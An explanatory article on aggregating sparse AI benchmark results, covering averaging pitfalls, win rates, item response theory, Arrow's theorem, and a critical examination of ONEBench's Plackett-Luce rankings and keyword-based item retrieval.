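# Combining many AI benchmarks into one estimate of ability

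## Why benchmark scores cannot simply be averaged

A benchmark tests what AI models can do, using a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the share of items a model gets right. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, from elementary mathematics to US foreign policy (Federiakin, 2025, *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*). Thousands of benchmarks now exist, and no model takes all of them. Comparing the ability of two models, or measuring how fast AI is improving, therefore requires combining scores from different benchmarks into a single estimate. Averaging, the obvious method, works tolerably when every model has taken the same tests but can fail badly when they have not.

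### A table that is mostly empty

A score matrix has a row for each AI model, a column for each benchmark, and a cell for each model's score on each benchmark. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores up to May 2026 for 188 AI models and 316 benchmarks. They found scores for 4,493 of the 59,408 cells, or 7.6%. They then merged near-duplicates and kept only AI models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. This left 84 AI models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Even with a much stricter filter, which kept 41 AI models and 69 benchmarks, more than half the cells were empty.

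Many scores are missing, partly because a full round of evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take days, and partly because developers choose which results to publish. The gaps are therefore far from random. Popular AI models on popular benchmarks are over-represented, and other combinations have few scores. The existing scores are also not all measured in the same way. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than five points.

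Benchmarks also become less useful as AI models improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that a test separates models only in the middle of its range, because a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, and a good one and a superb one both score 100%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores bunch together near the top. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on each of 60 benchmarks with the gap that chance alone could produce. By this measure, 29 of the 60 were saturated. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Saturation was not visibly different among benchmarks that kept their test questions secret, though only four of the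 60 did.

The count of 29 depends a good deal on how one estimates chance variation. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n items as if it had only √n, so that the largest tests do not dominate. A test of 1,000 items with a top score of 90% would therefore count as saturated even if the scores of five AI models were spread over nearly five points. When they used the full n, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, out of five, although the order from most to least saturated barely changed.

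Saturation leaves more scores missing, because developers stop reporting results on tests that no longer separate the best models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no published scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500, the two tests on which the Indian AI models do best. Those missing scores are not evidence of weakness, although a developer may also omit a result because it is poor. The set of useful tests also changes over time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) followed 14 benchmarks and 39 AI models from 2019 to 2025 and found that scores on different benchmarks passed 90% at different times, so there may be no test that is informative about both an AI model from 2020 and one from 2025.

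### Three AI models and two tests

A small invented case is enough to show what the holes do to an average.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Mean of the tests taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | not taken | 90 |
| Model B | 95% | 40% | 67.5 |
| Model C | not taken | 60% | 60 |

Model B beat model A on the only test they share, and model C beat B on the only test those two share, so the sensible order is C, B, A. Ranking the models by their averages reverses that order. A comes first because it never took the hard test, which lowered B's average.

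Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of AI models that the rankings place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical and -1, its lowest value, when one is the reverse of the other. Here averaging puts all three pairs in the wrong order, so tau is -1.

The usual ways of handling missing scores do not help much. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (2026) considers several for its own incomplete records and finds a bias in each. In the table above, dropping every AI model with a missing score would leave only B, and dropping every test with a missing score would leave nothing. The paper chooses to replace each missing score with the average score on that test because this is the simplest well-defined option.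 Here, that gives A an assumed 50% on the hard test and C an assumed 92.5% on the easy one. The means become 70 for A, 67.5 for B and 76.25 for C. C is now correctly ranked first, but A is still ranked above B.

### Mean score and mean win rate

Most leaderboards use one of two shortcuts. The mean score is the average of an AI model's results. The mean win rate is the share of rivals the model beats on each test, averaged over the tests, and it doesn't depend on how large the winning margins are.

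The best-known user of the second method, the win rate, is *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a framework from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) for running many benchmarks under uniform conditions. It has been in maintenance mode since June 2026. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) explains that the framework uses win rates because its tests have different metrics. Some count exact matches, while the translation test uses BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. An average of these scores has no clear meaning, whereas "beat 80% of rivals" means the same thing on any test. The paper also notes that a win rate can't be interpreted without knowing who the rivals were.

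Even where every score is a percentage, the mean has a hidden dependence on the tests. Averaging treats all items as equally hard, an assumption that Federiakin calls almost never true. Tests with a wide spread of scores also count for more than tests with a narrow one. Suppose X leads Y by 10 points on one test and trails by 8 on another, so that X wins on average. Replace some of the first test's answer key with random labels until the lead shrinks to 5 points. Y now wins on average, though X is still ahead on the first test and behind on the second. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, did this to a real leaderboard, Open LLM, and the ranking changed substantially. (What they call Kendall's tau is the share of reversed pairs, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals (1 - tau)/2 in the usual definition.)

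The mean win rate is immune to that trick, since it uses only the order of the AI models on each test. It amounts to an average of ranks. With M AI models and no missing scores, *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting time series, derives the exact relation:

mean win rate = 1 - (mean rank - 1) / (M - 1)

Ranks, however, depend on which other models are included. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) give an example with three tests in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*. One AI model scores 10, 10, 10 and another scores 12, 12, 8. The second wins two of the three tests, so its average win rate, the share of other models it beats, is 2/3 against 1/3 for the first. Then a third model is added that scores 9, 9, 9. The first model beats it on every test, so the first model's win rates become 0.5, 0.5 and 1, while the second's become 1, 1 and 0. Both now average 2/3, and adding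 another weak model like the third would put the first ahead. They found the same effect in HELM's data, where the top two models swapped places depending on whether the list included Cohere Medium, a smaller sibling of one of them. Such cases are unlikely to be rare, because developers routinely release a model in several sizes.

No method of combining ranks removes the difficulty entirely. Zhang and Hardt adapt a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections, treating tests as voters and AI models as candidates. Any rule that uses only the order of the models on each test, and must work for every possible set of orders, fails at least one of three reasonable requirements: a model that beats another on every test must rank above it overall, no single test may determine the overall ranking regardless of the others, and the order of two models must not depend on which other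 models are included.

Missing scores also distort the win rate. HELM's formula skips any test that an AI model did not take, and Perlitz and colleagues show that a developer could gain from this by withholding a bad result. An AI model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 averages 0.6, but without the third result it averages 0.9. In the three-model table the win rate gives the right order (1 for C, 0.5 for B, 0 for A), but only by luck. Suppose two weak AI models join, taking only the easy test and scoring 50% and 40%. A now beats two of its three rivals on that test, so its win rate rises to 2/3 and it overtakes B. B stays at 0.5 because it still beats everybody on the easy test and loses to C on the hard one.

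The win rate is, however, harder than the mean score to cheat by training a model on the tests, in effect teaching it the answers. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines how many tests a developer would have to train an AI model on to bring it to first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 24 tasks, the median was 22 tasks under the mean win rate and 13 under the mean score. But the win rate can still be manipulated by changing which models are compared. HELM's more recent leaderboards, such as the ones for long documents and for Arabic that Stanford CRFM published in late 2025, report the mean score.

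Both shortcuts depend on the choice of tests. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argued that a method can look good only if it suits the tests the field happens to favour. Perlitz and colleagues redrew HELM's 16 core test areas at random a thousand times and concluded that a different but equally valid selection would quite likely have changed the ranking and the winner. Rankings are more stable when the tasks are all of one kind. *DashArena* (2026) ranks eight AI models by the data dashboards they build. When it left out one topic at a time, each new ranking had a tau of at least 0.857 with the full ranking, which means that at most two of the 28 pairs of models changed order.

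Methods that improve on these shortcuts must overcome two obstacles. First, benchmarks use different metrics, and even a shared percentage scale hides differences in difficulty. Second, different AI models have answered different items. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) calls such data sparse when few AI models have taken a given test, and unpaired when the AI models that took it answered mostly different questions on it. Some methods pool individual items across benchmarks, while others fit a common scale to whole-benchmark scores.

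### Ability, difficulty and the logit

The common-scale approach comes from educational testing, where pupils who sat different exams also have to be compared. It assumes that each AI model has a latent ability, a quantity nobody observes directly and which a statistical model infers from the scores in order to explain them. Item response theory (IRT) is the family of statistical models that estimates the abilities of test-takers and the difficulties of questions together. Its basic curve is

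score = sigmoid(slope × (ability - difficulty)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises around that point. For example, if ability is 1.5, difficulty is 1 and the slope is 2, the difference between ability and difficulty is 0.5, and multiplying it by the slope gives 1. Sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the expected score is 73%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses the curve to give the probability of getting a single item right, while Epoch AI applies it to the score on a whole benchmark. The basic form has a floor at zero, which doesn't quite fit a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing alone earns about 25%.

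The logit, log(p / (1 - p)), inverts the curve, turning a score p into a position on the ability scale. It stretches the differences between scores near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 55% is a step of 0.20 logits, while going from 90% to 95% is a step of 0.75, because the first removes a tenth of the remaining errors and the second removes half.

To estimate abilities from the three-model table, we can assume that both tests have a slope of 1 and set B's ability at 0, since only differences matter. On the easy test A's logit is 2.20 and B's is 2.94, which places A at -0.75. On the hard test B's logit is -0.41 and C's is 0.41, which places C at 0.81. This correctly ranks C first, B second and A third. Other slopes would change the distances between the models but not their order. The curve also predicts the missing scores, 24% for A on the hard test and 98% for C on the easy one. If B had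 skipped the hard test, nothing would connect A to C, and no statistical model could determine which was better.

If all the AI models have taken the same test, estimating latent ability may add very little to averaging their scores. Stanford CRFM reported in June 2025 that, on a shared test, ability estimates from the simplest IRT model, which gives every item the same slope, ranked AI models exactly as their average scores did. The case for estimating latent ability is strongest when some models' scores are missing.

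### Tables of low rank

More generally, missing cells in a table can be filled in when the table has low rank. A table's rank is roughly how many numbers per row and per column are needed to reproduce it. In a table of rank one, each row has one number, each column has one number, and every cell is the product of the two. If one row is 10, 20, 30 and the next begins with 15, the rest of that row has to be 30 and 45. A table of rank two is the sum of two such tables, so it needs two numbers per row and per column. Real scores never fit exactly, so in practice "low rank" means that a few numbers per row and column reproduce the table approximately.

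In the IRT curve, the logit of each predicted score equals the AI model's ability times the benchmark's slope, minus a constant for that benchmark. The table of logits therefore has rank one, apart from a constant shift in each benchmark's column.

Only data can show how many numbers are needed to describe each AI model's public benchmark scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimate about two. Hofmann and colleagues analyzed item-by-item results from six older benchmarks and got better results by fitting a separate ability for each benchmark than by fitting either one ability for all six or several abilities at once.

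## ONEBench: pooling questions and ranking AI models on them

One way to combine benchmarks with incompatible scores is to compare AI models on individual items. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) pooled the items from existing benchmarks and ranked AI models by their results on whichever items each had taken. The method uses only how the models rank on each item, so it works even when items are scored with different metrics and models have taken different items.

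### The pool

ONEBench has two pools, one for language models and one for AI models that handle images as well as text. The language pool takes most of its items from HELM and from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available AI models. By the sizes Ghosh and colleagues list, its 13 datasets hold about 35,000 items on subjects including mathematics, law, medicine and translation. The pool also contains 51,000 votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a website where people pick the better of two AI models' answers to the same prompt. It covers the 100 most downloaded AI models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 79 from HELM. The image-and-text pool has far more items (about 540,000) but fewer AI models, with 25 from VHELM, HELM's visual counterpart, and 14 from a suite called LMMs-Eval.

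Contributors can add items, AI models or results at any time. Users can also rank the models on a single topic by searching for the items closest to it in meaning or filtering items by labels such as task type.

Every item in the pool counts equally, so benchmarks with more items have more influence. MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, supply about two thirds of the scored language items, while the mathematics test MATH supplies about 3%. In the visual pool, VQAv2 alone supplies about 40%. Pooling therefore doesn't get rid of the arbitrary choice of tests. It weights each benchmark by the number of questions its makers happened to write, whereas an average over benchmarks weights them all equally.

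### One ranking per item

For each item, ONEBench ranks the AI models that took it by their scores. If three models translate a sentence and get BLEU scores of 0.42, 0.31 and 0.30, they rank first, second and third. On a multiple-choice question, the models that answered correctly tie for first and the others tie for last. A vote in Chatbot Arena is a ranking of two models. Since all these results are now rankings, a single procedure can combine them.

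An item that every AI model gets right, or every one gets wrong, puts nobody above anybody and so says nothing about the order.

### The Plackett-Luce formula

To combine the rankings, Ghosh and colleagues use a statistical model named after Robin Plackett and Duncan Luce. It gives each AI model a positive weight, w, and fills the places in a ranking from the top. The chance of coming first is an AI model's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The winner then drops out and the remaining AI models compete for second place in the same way. For three AI models,

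P(A first, B second, C third) = w_A / (w_A + w_B + w_C) × w_B / (w_B + w_C)

With weights of 4, 2 and 1, this probability is 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.38. The order B, A, C has a probability of about 0.23, and the reverse order, C, B, A, about 0.05.

Adding up the three orders in which A finishes above B gives 2/3, which is 4/(4 + 2). C's weight has dropped out. In general,

P(A above B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

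This formula for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia point out in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that it is Plackett-Luce restricted to pairs. ONEBench uses the pairwise version. It splits the ranking on each item into pairs of AI models, which makes the calculation faster.

The weights come from maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the observed results most probable. Suppose A finishes above B on 20 of the 30 items that separate them, and B finishes above C on 20 of another 30. The best-fitting weights for A, B and C are then 4, 2 and 1. They imply that A would beat C four times in five, although A and C were never tested on the same item.

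The method has a close connection to item response theory. Assume the simplest IRT curve, with a slope of 1, and assume that two AI models' errors on an item are independent once their abilities are given. The odds that A answers correctly are then e^(ability of A - difficulty). Now take only the items that exactly one of A and B gets right. The odds that it was A are the ratio of the two AI models' odds:

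e^(ability of A - difficulty) / e^(ability of B - difficulty) = e^(ability of A - ability of B)

The difficulty cancels, leaving the Bradley-Terry formula with each weight equal to e^ability, so a pool can combine results on easy and hard items without estimating how hard any of them is.

The three-model table from the previous section provides a check. On the easy test, A scored 90% and B 95%, so their odds are 9 and 19, and A's weight is 0.47 times B's. On the hard test, B scored 40% and C 60%, so C's weight is 2.25 times B's. The weights correctly rank the models C, B, A from strongest to weakest. The logarithms of 0.47 and 2.25 are -0.75 and 0.81, the same abilities that the logit calculation gave.

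### When the results determine the weights

Doubling every weight changes none of the probabilities, so the data can only ever fix the ratios between weights. Ghosh and colleagues settle the matter by including a baseline, commonly an AI model that answers at random, and setting its score to zero. (Their scores are on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying all the weights by a constant becomes adding a constant.)

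Even the ratios can be estimated only if enough comparisons connect the AI models. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that finite weights with unique ratios exist when a chain of wins leads from every AI model to every other one, where each model in the chain has beaten the next at least once. If an AI model has never lost, raising its weight always improves the fit, so no finite weight fits best. If two groups of AI models have no items in common, the ratio between a weight in one group and a weight in the other could be anything.

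A baseline can also help here if its answers are included in the rankings. A random guesser can take any multiple-choice test at no cost. It usually loses to each model but occasionally beats it, so arrows run both ways between them. *Plackett-Luce Models for Rankings* (2023), a software package for the same statistical model, offers a similar fix, adding an imaginary competitor to link groups that have never been compared with each other.

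But such a link can be misleading, because a guesser does equally well on easy and hard questions. Imagine two equally able AI models, X and Y. X takes only an easy test and scores 90%. Y takes only a hard one and scores 50%, as X would have. On four-option questions, the guesser scores 25% on both tests. X's odds are 27 times the guesser's and Y's are only 3 times, so X gets nine times Y's weight even though they are equally able. The baseline makes the calculation possible, but measuring how much harder Y's test is requires results from AI models that have taken both tests.

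Given proper connections, the method needs little data. Ghosh and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that the number of rankings has to grow only slightly faster than the number of AI models.

### How well it reproduces the leaderboards

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method separately on four collections of results. For each collection, they used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings from the method and four rival methods with the ranking by mean score.

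Elo, the rating system used in chess, goes through the comparisons one at a time and adjusts two ratings after each, so the result depends on their order. The "LMArena ranking" fits Bradley-Terry weights to all the comparisons at once. The other two are voting rules. Borda gives an AI model one point for each model ranked below it, and Dowdall gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on.

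| Method | HELM | Open LLM Leaderboard | VHELM | LMMs-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONEBench | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| LMArena ranking | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Elo | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Borda | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Dowdall | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

ONEBench comes first or joint first everywhere. Its VHELM figure is 0.79 in the comparison with Borda and Dowdall. A tau of 0.64 still means a good deal of disagreement. On LMMs-Eval, about 16 of the 91 pairs formed by its 14 AI models are in a different order from the mean scores.

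The "ground truth" here is the mean score, which ONEBench is supposed to replace. If the mean is a poor guide, agreement with it is only weak evidence in ONEBench's favor. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is suboptimal, but say that real data offer no other ground truth.

This matters more for some of the four columns than for others. On the Open LLM Leaderboard every item is right or wrong, so averaging is reasonable. Most methods agree with the mean there, so a tau of 0.99 mainly rules out a serious mistake. The visual suites mix several metrics, so Ghosh and colleagues had to rescale the numerical ones to run from 0 to 1 before averaging, and a different rescaling could have produced a different "truth". When ONEBench and the mean disagree on LMMs-Eval, we can't tell from the figures which of them is wrong.

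The margin over the LMArena ranking is also puzzling. Ghosh and colleagues attribute their method's success to avoiding assumptions built into Elo. But the LMArena ranking and the pairwise version of Plackett-Luce use the same formula, and they'd have the same best-fitting weights if they used the same pairs, equally weighted. The gap between 0.64 and 0.42 must come from something else, such as which pairs each procedure uses or how it treats ties. Ties are a plausible cause because most pairs may be tied on a right-or-wrong item, and a procedure can drop them or count each as half a win for both sides. The table is therefore not evidence that Plackett-Luce is a better statistical model than Bradley-Terry.

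A simulation avoids the problem of ground truth because the experimenter knows the true order. Ghosh and colleagues simulated 100 systems, each with a fixed quality plus random noise, on 1,000 measurements mixing raw scores, pass/fail results and pairwise comparisons. ONEBench's tau with the true order was 0.92 at the highest noise level and 0.99 at the lowest, against 0.88 and 0.93 for the LMArena ranking. However, the noise followed a Gumbel distribution, which is the kind of noise that makes the Plackett-Luce formula true. The simulation therefore shows that the method works when its assumption holds, but not how well it works on AI models that break the assumption.

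### Removing 95% of the data

Ghosh and colleagues tested how missing data affects ONEBench's rankings. In one set of runs they deleted whole items at random, and in another they deleted individual AI models' results on items. They report that the rankings matched the leaderboards about as closely with 95% of the data deleted as with none deleted, and conclude that evaluation could cost a twentieth as much. In the simulation, at the lowest noise level, tau was 0.97 with 90% of the measurements missing, 0.95 with 95% missing and 0.89 with 99% missing.

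Some of this robustness comes from the size of the pools. The Open LLM Leaderboard contributes about 28,000 items, so 5% of them is still 1,400. A plain average over 1,400 random items has a standard error of at most 1.3 percentage points, so averaging would also hold up well when whole items are deleted. The runs that delete individual results are the more relevant test, because they leave each AI model with results on a different set of items.

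However, those deletions were random, unlike the gaps in real score tables. Plackett-Luce can handle an AI model that wasn't run on a hard test, as long as other AI models connect that test to the rest, but it can't correct for developers withholding results they dislike. The four comparisons with leaderboards also don't test how well ONEBench places AI models from different collections on one scale, because each comparison uses a single collection.

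### What a ranking throws away

A win by 0.31 to 0.30 on a translation counts as much as a win by 0.90 to 0.10. An AI model that is slightly better than another on 60 translations and far worse on the other 40 will therefore rank above it, which is not what most users would want.

Much less information is lost on right-or-wrong items than on items with graded metrics. If model A gets 90% of 1,000 items right and model B gets 60%, A wins 300 more items than it loses, however their errors overlap, so the wins and losses still reflect the size of the gap.

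Ghosh and colleagues accept the loss for several reasons. Raw scores are often badly calibrated, even within one metric, so comparisons can be more accurate in practice than the scores behind them. Scores also shift with a prompt's wording or examples, and rankings may shift less. They cite a 2019 study in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for image classifiers and found that accuracy changed but the order of the classifiers stayed much the same. They also expect rankings to be less vulnerable to developers tuning their AI models to a test.

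The argument about calibration is the best of these. Recht's finding concerns the order of classifiers on a whole test set, where thousands of images average out the noise. ONEBench takes its rankings from single items, where the order of two similar AI models is nearly random. If the final ranking is stable, it has to be because there are many items, and that stability would need its own evidence.

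### Two meanings of independence

Ghosh and colleagues list "independence from irrelevant alternatives" as one of their method's virtues. The phrase can refer to two different properties, and ONEBench has only one of them.

Luce's version assumes that the odds of A finishing above B do not depend on who else is competing. The formula builds in this assumption, so if A has a weight of 4 and B has a weight of 2, the odds are 2 to 1 whether or not C competes.

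Arrow's version, from the theorem that Zhang and Hardt applied to benchmarks, concerns the final ranking: whether A ranks above B overall must depend only on how A and B compare with each other in the data. ONEBench does not have this property. An example from Noothigattu and colleagues makes the failure plain:

| Pair | Wins |
|---|---|
| A against B | 3 to 2 |
| A against C | 3 to 2 |
| B against C | 10 to 1 |

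With only A and B in the data, A ranks first. When C is added, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores on the logarithmic scale are 0 for A, 0.32 for B and -1.26 for C. B now ranks above A, although no result between them has changed, because B beat C by a wide margin and A beat C only narrowly.

No set of weights fits the table well, because A's identical records against B and C imply that B and C are equals, and they aren't. If Luce's assumption about probabilities held for the AI models and the data were plentiful, adding C would not change the estimated ratio of A's weight to B's. So the final ranking is unaffected by irrelevant alternatives only to the extent that this assumption holds, and AI models with different specialities will often violate it.

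Real leaderboards show this kind of instability. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked AI models on HELM's MMLU results by their average rank on accuracy, speed and length of answer. This is the Borda method, which gives the same order as the mean win rate. When they added Llama 2, the least accurate of the 16 AI models, to the ranking for high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, below two AI models it had been ahead of. They found such reversals in 44 of 57 subjects. Using Bradley-Terry instead would not prevent them, because it always produces the same order as Borda when every pair of competitors has met equally often and there are no ties.

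### Escaping Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem assumes that the tests could rank the AI models in any combination of orders. If actual results are more regular, a well-behaved ranking may still exist. Gordienko and colleagues studied when this happens for pairwise majority, the rule that puts A above B if more voters prefer A to B than the reverse. Their voters are metrics rather than items. Pairwise majority automatically satisfies Arrow's independence condition, because the order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two. But it can produce cycles. On the formal logic questions in MMLU, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two metrics to one.

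Such circles are uncommon when the voters measure similar things. Across all the combinations of AI models, metrics and subjects, the majority order was consistent 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. It was consistent every time with three measures of accuracy, and 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

On right-or-wrong items in a pool like ONEBench's, a majority vote between two models favors the one with more correct answers. If every model has taken every item, the majority order is the order by number of correct answers, so it can't contain cycles. Plain averaging then also satisfies Arrow's independence condition. Arrow's theorem becomes an obstacle when scores are graded, when whole tests are the voters, or when results are missing. When the items are right-or-wrong and the results are complete, switching from averages to fitted weights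 can sacrifice independence for little gain.

### Majorities and merged data

The example with A, B and C also violates another principle from voting theory, pairwise majority consistency. A beat B and C, and B beat C, so the majority order is A, B, C, but the fitted weights give a different order. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this can happen with a large class of statistical models, including Bradley-Terry. They also generated random sets of results for three competitors, each with a clear majority order, and Bradley-Terry gave a different order in 16.6% of cases.

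Noothigattu and colleagues don't regard such cases as pathological, because the method lets a strong preference outweigh a weak one. That seems reasonable for estimating general ability, but somebody choosing between A and B for a job resembling the test items would do better to look at their head-to-head record.

Separability is the requirement that if A ranks above C in two sets of data, it also ranks above C when they are merged. Maximum likelihood violates this too. Suppose that on law items A beats C by 6 to 4 and C beats B by 100 to 1. On medical items A again beats C by 6 to 4, but B beats A by 100 to 1. (The win counts are from Noothigattu and colleagues; the subjects are invented.) A ranks above C in each subject. When the subjects are merged, however, C ranks first, because its large lead over B and B's large lead over A outweigh A's 12 to 8 lead over C. This is awkward for a system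 whose users are meant to combine parts of a pool as they please.

Ghosh and colleagues reply that the problem doesn't arise in practice. They split each collection into random halves five times and looked at the pairs of AI models that ranked in the same order in both halves. The combined ranking kept that order in 100% of cases for both ONEBench and LMArena, while Elo kept it in 83% to 97%.

The test is too easy to be conclusive. Two random halves of one collection contain mostly the same AI models, and each pair is compared about as often in one half as in the other, whereas the counterexample depends on different pairs being compared in different datasets. If all pairs are compared equally often within each half, and ties count as half a win, Bradley-Terry cannot violate separability, because it then ranks models by total wins, and each model's total in the merged data is the sum of its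 totals in the two halves. A harder test would merge data from different subjects, or benchmarks taken by different AI models. ONEBench reports no experiment on majority consistency. It acknowledges the violation and notes that every statistical model makes assumptions that may fail.

### Diverse tests and stable rankings

A pool that covers everything from translation to law will contain items that rank AI models very differently. Zhang and Hardt argue that such diversity makes the overall ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes, and they measured both diversity and sensitivity on 18 leaderboards. Their measure of diversity is 0 when all the tests on a leaderboard rank the AI models identically and 1 when the rankings are as different as random ones. Their measure of sensitivity is the largest change in the overall ranking that they could cause with an irrelevant alteration. For the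 seven leaderboards based on averages, they replaced some of the correct answers with random labels. For the eleven based on win rates, they took the top fifth of the AI models and added whichever of the others most changed the order of that top fifth.

Diversity and sensitivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for win rates. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and random labels could reverse the order of 54% of its model pairs. For GLUE, an older set of similar language tasks, the figures were 0.16 and 11%. On more than half of the win-rate leaderboards, adding weaker models could move a top model by at least half the length of the list.

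These are worst cases, found by a deliberate search, and ordinary additions will usually do less damage. Part of the trade-off is unavoidable, because the overall order has to depend on how much each test counts unless all the tests agree. A perfectly stable leaderboard would be one that repeated a single test. Zhang and Hardt find that real leaderboards do no better than a straight line between that extreme and pure randomness.

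Zhang and Hardt did not measure Plackett-Luce rankings, and Ghosh and colleagues ran no equivalent test. Ghosh and colleagues do object to Zhang and Hardt's framing of a leaderboard as an election, in which the aim is a fair compromise between voters who want different things. ONEBench treats the items as noisy measurements of a true order, so more items bring the estimate closer to the truth. The distinction is fair if one underlying order exists. If AI models have different strengths in different fields, more items only make the ranking more precise for the particular mixture in the pool, and a ranking that changes when VQAv2 makes up 20% of the items instead of 40% is as much a compromise as an election result. Zhang and Hardt also suspect that rankings become less stable as the list of candidates grows, and an ever-expanding pool would lengthen that list.

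### ONEBench since 2024

Ghosh and colleagues presented ONEBench at ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics, in Vienna in the summer of 2025. The pool shows little sign of having grown since. In January 2026, the web page for *ONEBench to Test Them All* had a summary and a citation, but no live leaderboard or record of additions. The language models in the published pool are from 2024 or earlier, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the newest. HELM, one of the pool's main sources, is in maintenance mode.

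Other groups continue to collect results item by item. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, from April 2026, introduced WILD, a dataset of answers from 65 AI models to 109,564 items. AIMS, a group at Stanford, publishes response tables for individual benchmarks, and its entry for *BiGGen-Bench* covers 4,589 items and 103 test-takers. Zhang and Hardt's research group, Social Foundations of Computation, has released *BenchBench* (2024), software that measures the diversity and sensitivity of any leaderboard. None of these groups describes its work as a continuation of ONEBench.

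## Building a test from a keyword

A biochemist who wants help designing antibody experiments has little use for a ranking that mixes immunology with translation and school arithmetic. In ONEBench, the biochemist can type "immunology" or "antibodies" and get a ranking of AI models on the items closest to that query. Whether the ranking reflects knowledge of immunology depends on which items the search finds.

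### From a query to a ranking

The search uses text embeddings. A text embedding is a vector, usually of several hundred numbers, that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Ghosh and colleagues use one such network for the language pool and another, which handles both images and text, for the visual pool. The closeness of the query's vector q to an item's vector x is their cosine similarity:

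cosine similarity = (q · x) / (|q| × |x|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

ONEBench takes the k items nearest to the query and drops any whose similarity to it falls below a cut-off, which Ghosh and colleagues tuned to 0.3 for the language pool and 0.7 for the visual one. Each network has its own typical range of similarities, so the higher cut-off doesn't mean that the visual search is stricter.

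ONEBench can find machine translation items without using embeddings, because items are labeled by task. Some benchmarks also record the subject area or the type of image. ONEBench then fits Plackett-Luce weights to the stored results on the selected items. No AI model has to answer new questions, so a custom ranking takes almost no computation.

### How accurate the search is

Ghosh and colleagues tried 40 concepts, from macroeconomics to German shepherds, on the language pool. They tried the same 40 plus ten visual concepts on the image-and-text pool. Expert annotators marked which retrieved items matched each concept.

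The main measure is average precision, which is higher when a search puts relevant items nearer the top. For each relevant item, it takes the share of results up to and including that item that are relevant, then averages these shares. If the first and third results are relevant and the second is not, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. The mean over all concepts was 0.85 for language and 0.73 for the visual pool. The annotators mostly agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.79 for language and 0.91 for the visual pool.

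Results for individual keywords vary widely around the means. In the language pool, average precision was 1.00 for "makeup" and 0.54 for "food chain". In the visual pool, it was 0.22 for "makeup" and 1.00 for "food chain". The measure also does not account for relevant items that the search missed, because the annotators judged only the items it returned.

### Mentioning a topic and testing it

An item can match a keyword without testing knowledge of it. Kirchhoff's laws describe how currents and voltages add up in an electrical circuit. For a query on these laws, Ghosh and colleagues show example items from MMLU and two sets of school science questions. The items concern circuits in general, such as what a resistor does, and an AI model could answer them without any knowledge of Kirchhoff's laws. Average precision for this query was 0.66.

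The examples for "perfume" are odder. One is about which company makes two named perfumes, another is about free samples in magazines, and a third is an arithmetic problem about a company creating new scents. The other two come from HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a text. The texts here are from how-to articles on storing and choosing perfume. An AI model might do well on this set because it is good at arithmetic or familiar with how-to articles.

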